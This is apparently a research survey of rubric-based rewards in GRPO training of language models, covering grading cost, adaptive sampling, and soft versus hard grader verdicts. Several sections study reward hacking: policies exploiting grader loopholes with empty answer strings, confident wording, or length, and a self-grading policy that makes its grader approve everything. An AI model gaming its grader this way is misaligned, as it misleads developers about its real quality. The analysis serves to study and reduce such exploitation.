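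GRPO experiments that change only the number of grades per criterion are hard to find. Pan and colleagues trained with six paraphrased prompts per criterion, but their baseline used one prompt and different weights. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) averaged eight independent verdicts for every rollout while training a Gemini model on mathematics problems. In their baseline, the grader's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. They didn't vary the number of verdicts, and the grader judged whole answers instead of criteria, but the result fits the theory that averaging removes only the errors that change from one grading to the next.

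### The cost of one training step

Online training has to pay for grading at every step. The number of judgments is

$$\text{prompts} \times \text{rollouts} \times \text{criteria} \times \text{samples}.$$

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses 64 prompts per update with 8 rollouts each, or 512 responses. Its grader reads the whole rubric at once, so each update needs 512 judgments. Grading 7.5 criteria separately, the average number in *Rubrics as Rewards*, would take 64 × 8 × 7.5 = 3,840 judgments per update. Sampling each of those judgments 25 times would bring the total to 96,000.

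The cost depends more on the number of tokens than on the number of judgments. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, a request to grade one medical criterion averaged 1,137 input tokens and 6 output tokens. The table below applies those lengths to the 3,840 judgments, but assumes 300 output tokens when the grader reasons first. It uses the prices that *RubricEM* (2026) assumes for one commercial grader, which are $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens.

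| Grading method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short verdict, or one token-probability reading | 4.4 million | 0.02 million | $4.50 |
| 25 short verdicts, one shared prompt | 4.4 million | 0.58 million | $7.82 |
| 25 short verdicts, prompt sent each time | 109 million | 0.58 million | $113 |
| One verdict after reasoning | 4.4 million | 1.2 million | $11.30 |
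| 25 verdicts after reasoning, one shared prompt | 4.4 million | 28.8 million | $177 |

Repeated short verdicts make sense mainly when the interface hides the probabilities. If it shows them, one reading gives the value that the 25 verdicts can only approximate, for less money. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found that a single pass scored with token probabilities matched a grader that returned discrete scores 16 times. Repeating the probability-based pass 16 times raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, and most of the gain came early. The paper attributes the smaller later gains to biases that the repeated evaluations share on harder examples.

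Repeating a grade is easier to justify when the grader reasons first, because one token probability can't show whether a different chain of reasoning would have reached a different verdict, but this is also when repetition costs the most. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of graders on individual criteria, found that reasoning about one criterion at a time was more reliable than judging a whole checklist without reasoning. A developer might get more from one reasoned verdict at $11.30 than from 25 unreasoned ones at $7.82, though no training experiment has compared the two directly.

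Extra reasoned judgments also stop helping at some point. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) had graders vote on whether mathematical proofs were correct. When at most 5% of correct proofs could be rejected, one grader caught 41.4% of the wrong proofs in one set with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64. In another set, it caught 35.6% with either number of votes.

**Cheaper ways to grade.** Grading several criteria in one request avoids sending the response again for each one. *RubricEM*, which trains models on long research tasks, estimates that scoring all rubric items together costs 60–70% less than scoring each separately. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) puts at most four criteria in a request. But in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues found that grading criteria together generally made both the judgments and the trained policy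 worse.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) runs its grader at a temperature of 0.1, which reduces noise without extra calls. However, the reward is then close to the most probable verdict and loses the information in the grader's probability.

Small runs can be cheap enough that the cost of repeated grades doesn't matter. *Autorubric* reports a grading cost of about $12 for 50 training steps, with an average of 7.44 criteria per prompt. At full price for every repeat, 25 grades per criterion would have cost about $300.

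### Sending repeats where the grader is unsure

Most criteria don't need 25 grades. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, GPT-5.5 judged each criterion three times without reasoning, and only 1.27% of its verdicts differed from the majority, so about 96% of the criteria got three identical verdicts. A developer could save money by grading those once or twice and grading only the uncertain criteria more times.

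*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents a method for choosing which item to grade next. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of the grader's scores for item $i$, and $n_i$ the number of scores it has so far. The method always grades the item with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, so the number of scores per item ends up roughly proportional to the item's variance. Since the variances are unknown at first, the method begins by grading every item equally often, then uses a cautious upper estimate of each variance in place of $\sigma_i^2$.

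They tested it on 1,000 responses, drawing grades from a stored set of 30 per response, and measured the largest error in any response's average score. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings, that error was 0.265 after 50,000 adaptive queries, compared with 0.413 after 50,000 evenly spread queries and 0.291 after 100,000. Across all eight combinations of grader and quality, the adaptive method with half the budget beat even spreading with the full budget four times and lost four times, so it is fair to say that it performed about as well with half the queries.

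This saving would be hard to get in a rubric reward. The equal-grading phase used 20,164 queries, or about 20 per response, which is already far more than most developers could afford for each criterion of each rollout. The method also controls the worst single error, while a rubric reward adds the criteria together. Here are 15 grades divided among three equally weighted criteria in three ways, ignoring rounding:

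| Probability of a pass | Equal grades | In proportion to variance | In proportion to standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| **Variance of the summed score** | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.059 |

Allocating grades in proportion to their variance leaves the weighted sum exactly as noisy as giving every criterion the same number, whatever the variances are. The noise is smallest when the number of grades for each criterion is proportional to $w_i\sigma_i$, its weight times its standard deviation. Even this allocation reduces the variance by only 18% here, and the developer would have to estimate $\sigma_i$ first.

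Adaptive grading works better for questions with a cutoff. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) counted how many of 100 responses a grader would give the top rating more than 75% of the time. By concentrating simulated calls on responses near that cutoff, it matched the accuracy of grading every response equally often with 81–88% fewer calls. In the simplest case, a majority of five votes decides a criterion, so the grader can stop as soon as three agree. This always gives the same verdict as all five votes would, and it takes 3.2 votes on average when the grader passes the criterion 95% of the time. Grading can't stop early this way when soft verdicts are averaged, because every further vote changes the average.

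Most adaptive sampling inside GRPO saves rollouts instead of grades. In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) predict how often the policy will solve each prompt and divide a fixed number of rollouts among the prompts to minimize noise in the update. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) generates a few rollouts per prompt and abandons the prompt if all of them look likely to succeed or all look likely to fail. It used 22% fewer rollouts than its most accurate baseline but was somewhat less accurate. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method that stops generating a group of responses if the partial responses look too alike.

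These methods depend on complete ties, which are common when a program returns a single pass or fail. Complete ties are much rarer with rubric rewards and almost never happen with soft verdicts, so a developer would need another rule for deciding that a group isn't worth finishing.

When a program checks part of the reward, that part can supply such a rule. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) first drops every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong, then asks a grader to rate the reasoning in the remaining groups. This halves the amount of grading. Adding the ratings before the filter would have broken the ties and kept groups whose responses don't differ in correctness.

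### Grading only the informative criteria

Rubric Response Theory (RRT), the method in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, saves grader calls by skipping criteria, which could matter a lot with long rubrics. On its medical dataset, each step had 32 prompts with 8 rollouts each and needed about 7,700 grader calls, or 30 criteria per response. Grading took 1,451 of the step's 2,274 seconds. Yet a criterion got the same verdict for every rollout in the group in 52% to 81% of cases, depending on the policy and dataset. Under a weighted sum, those verdicts don't affect the differences between the rollouts' scores.

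RRT assumes that each rollout has an overall quality $z$ and that the chance of passing a criterion rises with it:

$$P = \Phi\big(a(z-b)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $b$ is the criterion's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. A small network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The amount a verdict is expected to reveal about quality is its Fisher information:

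$$I = \frac{a^2\,\phi\big(a(z-b)\big)^2}{P(1-P)}$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. With $a = 1$, a criterion whose difficulty matches the rollout's quality has an information of 0.64. One that the rollout would pass 98% of the time has 0.12. Doubling $a$ quadruples the first figure.

The method adds up each ungraded criterion's information over the eight rollouts and has the grader judge all eight on the criterion with the highest total. It then updates its quality estimates and chooses another criterion, repeating until it reaches the budget. The grader judges every rollout on the same criteria, so none is judged on easier ones.

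The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. The scores below give the average percentage of available rubric points earned. Before training, the policy scored 70.0.

| Reward | Criteria graded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | all | 73.8 |
| Weighted sum | random half | 71.4 |
| RRT | all | 75.2 |
| RRT | random half | 73.2 |
| RRT | most informative half | 73.9 |
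| RRT | most informative 80% | 74.9 |

RRT with half the criteria matched ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. RRT also did fairly well with a random half, so most of that result comes from how it combines verdicts. Choosing the criteria rather than picking them at random added 0.7 points, but RRT still scored 1.3 points lower than it did with the full rubric. Each setting had a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

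The time saving is clearer. Grading half the medical criteria cut the median grading time from 1,457 to 735 seconds and the time for the whole step from 2,336 to 1,787 seconds, a 23.5% reduction. On science prompts, the median step was 28.7% shorter, but the slowest tenth of steps took at least 7,844 seconds, up from 3,169.

RRT uses hard verdicts, so these results don't show how well selection would work with soft ones. Selection also means that the grader rarely checks a criterion that nearly every response meets, because grading it gives little information. If the policy stopped meeting that criterion, the change might go unnoticed for some time. This would be dangerous for a safety criterion, which a developer should probably always grade.

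### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can pay either for more rollouts or for more gradings of each one. Let $\sigma_q^2$ be the variance of the rollouts' true rewards and $\sigma_g^2$ the variance that one grading adds. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the noise in an update with $N$ rollouts and $J$ gradings of each is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_q^2 + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{J}\right).$$

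If a rollout costs $c$ and a grading costs $g$, the total cost is $N(c + Jg)$. The noise for a given budget is lowest at

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{c}{g}\cdot\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_q^2}}.$$

In RRT's medical runs with the ordinary weighted sum, grading took 1,451 seconds and everything else took 823, so $c/g$ is about 0.57. Even if grading noise were as large as the real differences between rollouts, the best number of gradings per rollout, $J$, would be 0.75, so it is better to grade each rollout once and use the remaining time for more rollouts. If sharing the prompt made each extra grading take a tenth as long as the first, the best $J$ would rise to about four.

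One grade is enough when the grader is consistent. At GPT-5.5's disagreement rate, random noise in a reward built from 30 equally weighted criteria has a standard deviation of only about 0.02, if the errors are independent. If real differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, that noise is too small for repeated grades to help much.

Adding criteria also averages out noise, and unlike a repeated grade, a new criterion can check something the rubric missed. But a new criterion is worth the extra grading only if the rollouts differ on it. In the RLCF comparison, 25 scores helped with a checklist but not without one, which favors adding criteria over repeating grades.

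Adding rollouts or repeating grades doesn't correct a mistake that the grader makes consistently. A better grader can, but a larger one isn't always better. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang and colleagues trained with three graders and found that a 32B model was competitive with a 235B model and a leading commercial one. The commercial grader gave higher scores to longer responses, so more of the trained policy's outputs reached the length limit. Xie and colleagues got their best policy by training with a 1.7B classifier, which took less than a tenth as long to grade as an 8B model that wrote out its verdicts.

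A developer can also use an expensive grader for only some of the verdicts. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) uses a cheap verifier to check every response and a strong one to recheck a limited number of the passes. One version starts with the groups that have the fewest passes. In a group of eight with one pass, the passing response gets an advantage of 2.65, while in a group with seven passes, each gets only 0.38. A wrong pass in the first group is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as one in the second. For a rubric, the strong grader could recheck heavily weighted criteria that only one or two rollouts pass.

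## Grader errors under training pressure

During training, the policy moves toward whatever the grader overrates. The damage from a grading error therefore depends on how much reward the error gives and whether the policy can learn to get more of that reward, both of which soft verdicts affect.

### Reducing errors or spreading them

Soft verdicts reduce the credit for doubtful wrong passes, but they also pay something for unmet criteria that the grader correctly fails.

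If a response meets six of ten equally weighted criteria and the grader wrongly passes 5% of unmet criteria, hard verdicts give the response an average of 4 × 0.05 / 10 = 0.02 in unearned reward. If the grader's probability for an unmet criterion averages 0.15, soft verdicts give it 4 × 0.15 / 10 = 0.06, three times as much. The same grader can produce both figures if it assigns a probability of 0.90 to the 5% of unmet criteria that it wrongly passes and 0.11 to the rest. Soft verdicts then lower the credit for each wrong pass from 1 to 0.90 but raise the credit for each correct fail from 0 to 0.11, and there are 19 correct fails for every wrong pass.

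The larger total does no harm by itself. If every rollout gets the same surplus, subtracting the group mean removes it.

A surplus that depends on wording doesn't cancel. Suppose more confident wording in one rollout of a group of eight raises the grader's probability from 0.15 to 0.35 on each of the four unmet criteria. The table assumes that the six met criteria earn full credit in every rollout.

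| Verdict | Reward of the other seven | Reward of the confident one | Advantage of the confident one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Random draw | 0.66 on average | 0.74 on average | positive on average, but noisy |
| Soft | 0.66 | 0.74 | 2.65 |

If the reward uses the grader's most probable verdict, the policy can learn a trick that fools the grader only if some rollout happens to push the grader's probability past one half. With soft verdicts, which use the probability itself, any increase in the probability raises the reward, whether below or above one half. Verdicts drawn at random from that probability have the same effect on average.

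When the reward is the grader's probability, small improvements in content and in wording can both increase it, so the outcome of training depends on which raises the probability more easily.

### Which errors a policy finds

A high false-pass rate is harmless if the policy never writes the responses that trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems, using graders that compared each answer with a reference solution. Some graders accepted empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The paper defines the exposure of each such string as the rate at which the policy wrote it multiplied by the rate at which the grader accepted it.

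In 12 of their 36 main GRPO runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one of these strings. The first string it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-pass rate in only 6. The policy exploited the strings only on hard prompts, where a wrongly accepted string was often the only pass in its group and so got a large advantage.

The original policy wrote strings that exploit these loopholes in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues added such strings to its fine-tuning data before GRPO. The three control runs without the added strings showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Rubric graders also make subtler errors, such as accepting a vague claim. A policy can probably learn to exploit these without added examples, because ordinary responses already contain vague claims.

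Their graders returned hard verdicts. With soft verdicts, the average probability would replace the acceptance rate, which could change which loophole the policy finds first. Suppose the policy uses two empty phrases equally often. The grader gives the first a probability of 0.45 on every prompt. It gives the second 0.90 on 30% of prompts and 0.02 on the rest. If these probabilities are rounded to hard verdicts, the first phrase earns no reward and the second earns full credit 30% of the time. With soft verdicts, the first earns an average of 0.45 and the second 0.28, so training would favor the first phrase, which the grader scores close to 0.5 on every prompt.

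A grader error does more damage if its effect on the policy carries over to new prompts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0.5 for "I don't know", and 0 for a rejected answer.

One of their artificial graders accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After the policy's training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, as expected by chance. The policy had memorized the grader's mistakes on individual training questions. A grader that favored long answers had a much wider effect, with the policy giving longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

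A grader's errors about a category of questions can also spread to questions outside the training set. One grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. After training on its verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously known, none of which had appeared in training. To test the cause, Yue and Vance took a grader that was as lenient overall as the answer key and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. The policy refused to name 5% of former capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five graders didn't help, because they tended to make the same errors.

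Soft verdicts might have prevented this loss. The grader gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being correct as the capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold was about 0.98, so the answer earned 0. With a soft verdict, it would have earned 0.96, well above the 0.5 for not answering.

However, Yue and Vance had raised the threshold because, at 0.5, this grader accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer everything. A soft reward also makes answering worthwhile whenever the grader's probability exceeds 0.5, so it would probably have the same effect unless the developer recalibrated the grader first. Yue and Vance did not train on soft rewards, so neither prediction has been tested.

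### What hard verdicts do in rubric training

Mahmoud and colleagues provide a baseline for rubric rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, with binary verdicts throughout. Their reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's disagreements with this panel to those of two other graders, as shares of all verdicts:

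| Grader | False passes, medicine | False fails, medicine | False passes, science | False fails, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The false-pass rate among unmet criteria is higher than these shares. If the panel failed half of all criteria, for example, GPT-4o-mini would have passed about 21% of the unmet medical criteria and 40% of the unmet science ones.

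They checked the policy every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria that the grader had begun to pass since the previous check. They define the exploitation rate as the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected.

| Training grader | Field | Exploitation rate | Growth in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
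| GPT-4o-mini | science | rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward rose much less and then leveled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards stayed close together. The medical policies differed in a similar way on HealthBench. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

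Part of the rise in the exploitation rate may come from how the rate is calculated. A verdict that flips from fail to pass counts as a new pass, even if the grader had passed the same criterion two checks earlier. Once the policy stops making real improvements, these flips make up a larger share of the new passes. They can't explain the lower HealthBench score, though that score comes from only one training run per setting.

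GPT-4o-mini also looks less error-prone when its grades are compared with those of human experts. On a separate set of responses, its macro-F1 against expert labels was 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, compared with 79.4 to 81.3 for the panel models. Some of its disagreement with the panel may therefore come from standards that the stronger models share but experts do not.

**The errors that grew.** Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. They had GPT-5.4 describe why each error happened and sorted the descriptions into three groups:

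- In 36.0% of cases, the grader passed a criterion with several requirements when the response met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the response never stated.
- In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. The policy apparently produced more of the kinds of responses that the grader already misjudged, rather than exploiting the grader in a new way.

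Soft verdicts could reduce the first group of errors, since a grader might split its probability between the verdicts when a response meets half of a criterion. But the grading prompt in these runs asks for an explanation before each verdict, which would probably push the probability close to 0 or 1 and hide the uncertainty.

**Errors in the rubric.** Changing the kind of verdict a grader gives does not fix a rubric that rewards the wrong thing. For the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On 7-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something,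 so the policy could gain little reward by leaving things out. Even a perfectly calibrated grader would have given these responses high rewards.

**A stopping signal without a grader.** To detect when training stops helping, Mahmoud and colleagues show the policy the rubric and have it write responses. They measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed from the prompt. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In the four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. GPT-4o-mini's reward was still at or near its maximum at the end of training, so it could not be used to detect when training stopped helping. Because the measure uses only the policy's probabilities, it would also work with soft verdicts.

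### When the policy grades itself

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, on prompts with checkable instructions such as word limits and required keywords. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, and the reward was based on the share of items that the grader passed. The table shows accuracy on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow the instructions:

| Source of the verdicts | Training steps | IFEval |
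|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| Untrained copy of the policy, kept fixed | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| Rule-based program | 500 | 88.9% |
| The policy itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The policy itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |

The largest gain from a language-model grader was 11.1 points, with the grader giving one hard pass-or-fail verdict per item. Dash and colleagues used repeated votes only when the policy graded itself. Training with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader also produced a large gain, despite its high false-pass rate. One possible reason is that it is harder for a policy to get a false pass on a word limit than on a criterion about medical advice.

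The quality of the checklist mattered more than the size of the grader. After 200 steps with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, the policy scored 75.1% with checklists written by the untrained policy and 82.4% with those from DeepSeek-R1. Switching the grader to GPT-OSS-120B added another 1.6 points.

When the policy graded itself without safeguards, its reward rose but its accuracy fell by almost 19 points. Dash and colleagues attribute this to the grader coming to approve almost everything. When the policy and grader share weights, training can raise the reward by making the grader more lenient, whereas with a separate grader it can do so only by changing the responses. The results with a fixed copy of the policy as the grader support this explanation. The copy was no better at grading at the start, but training on its verdicts left accuracy unchanged, at least through step 200.

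Their safeguards combine several changes. The policy grades each item several times, and an item passes if at least 75% of the votes are "Yes". The policy also practices grading on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses, labeled by its votes when these agree strongly enough. Finally, a penalty discourages "Yes" votes on responses that failed at least one item. After 100 steps, the results were:

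| Safeguards | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Known labels, three votes, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| Same, with a weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| Recent responses added, three votes | 76.3% |
| Recent responses added, eight votes | 77.0% |

These runs ended at step 100, while the unprotected run collapsed by step 400, so it is unclear whether the safeguards prevent the collapse or only delay it. The individual improvements are also small, and each IFEval score has a sampling error of about 1.8 points because the benchmark has only 541 prompts.

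The last comparison changes the strictness of the vote as well as its noise. With three votes, a 75% threshold requires all three to be "Yes", but with eight votes it requires only six. An item with a 0.9 chance of "Yes" on each vote therefore passes 73% of the time with three votes and 96% with eight. Some of the gain may come from failing fewer good responses.

Using the share of "Yes" votes directly as a soft verdict would remove the threshold but would not prevent the collapse, and it could make the damage worse. Once the grader approves everything, hard verdicts tie and the updates stop. Soft verdicts close to 1 can still differ slightly, so GRPO could keep changing the policy even though the grader no longer distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

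### When one criterion depends on another

Adding up verdicts can give a response unearned credit even when each verdict is correct. Suppose a rubric has one criterion for explaining that a patient's potassium level is normal and a second for concluding that low potassium is probably not the cause of the symptoms. A response that misreads the level but guesses the right conclusion earns full credit for the second criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* models the dependencies between criteria to reduce such credit.

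Before training, a language model reads each rubric and marks which criteria depend on others. During training, the method lowers a criterion's probability when the criteria it depends on look unmet:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the grader's probability for criterion $i$, $q_i$ is the adjusted value that enters the weighted sum, and the product covers the criteria that $i$ depends on. The constant $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit for criterion $i$ that remains if criterion $j$ is unmet. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion $i$ applies only when $j$ is met.

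Suppose the grader gives the explanation a probability of 0.3 and the conclusion 0.9, and the explanation is a strong prerequisite for the conclusion. The conclusion then counts for 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.40. It would count for 0.9 in an ordinary weighted sum and 0 under a hard gate.

The probabilities on HealthBench are numbers that the grader writes next to its verdicts, so they are stated confidence and not token probabilities. For the writing and legal prompts, the method uses ratings or partial points scaled to the range from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores over the medical, writing and legal tests, each from three training runs:

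| How the reward combines criteria | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Dependency model | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The gain over the weighted sum is well supported. Scores varied by less than a point between runs, the gain remained when other models did the evaluation, and human raters preferred the new policy's responses in 72.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Random links between criteria made the Qwen policy slightly worse than the plain sum did, so the gain doesn't come simply from lowering some scores. A simpler method, which writes each dependency into the text of the criterion and then adds up the scores as usual, achieved about half the gain. It raised the average for the two policies from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the dependency model.

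The comparison with the hard gate is less convincing. When a criterion and its prerequisite both appeared to be met, the gate still kept only 19% of the criterion's credit on average. A gate should keep all of that credit unless another prerequisite fails, and 70% of dependent criteria have only one prerequisite. Failures further up a chain of prerequisites might explain some of the loss. On HealthBench, the gate also used binary decisions, while the other methods used probabilities.

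These comparisons show that graded values can let doubt about one criterion reduce the credit for another, which ordinary rubric rewards don't do. None of them tests soft verdicts themselves, because the weighted sum and the dependency model start from the same scores.

Making the conclusion's value depend on the explanation's probability creates a new target for exploitation. If confident wording raises the probability of the explanation from 0.3 to 0.6, the adjusted value of the conclusion rises from 0.40 to 0.61, even though the conclusion is unchanged. Before weighting, the policy gains 0.3 on the explanation and another 0.21 on the conclusion, whereas an ordinary sum would add only the 0.3. The dependency makes it harder to earn credit for a conclusion without its basis, but it also increases the reward for persuading the grader that the basis is there. A developer with a limited budget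 for stronger grading could spend it on criteria that many others depend on.

### Exploitation under hard and soft verdicts

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of how much policies exploit hard and soft verdicts from the same grader. The closest evidence is the experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which the 8B classifier overrated its policy by much more than the 8B model's written verdicts did. This is evidence against the soft reward, but the gap may come from errors particular to that classifier.

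A direct comparison would need a different measure from the exploitation rate, which counts criteria that switch from fail to pass. Soft verdicts change gradually and may never switch. The amount of unearned reward works for both:

$$U = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k\,(1-y_k)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In this formula, $c_k$ is the grader's hard or soft verdict, and $y_k$ is 1 if a trusted panel says the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. In the example with ten criteria, $U$ starts at 0.02 for hard verdicts and 0.06 for soft ones. That difference matters little if it is the same for every rollout. It is more useful to compare how much $U$ differs between rollouts for the same prompt, and how fast it grows as the policy trains on each reward.
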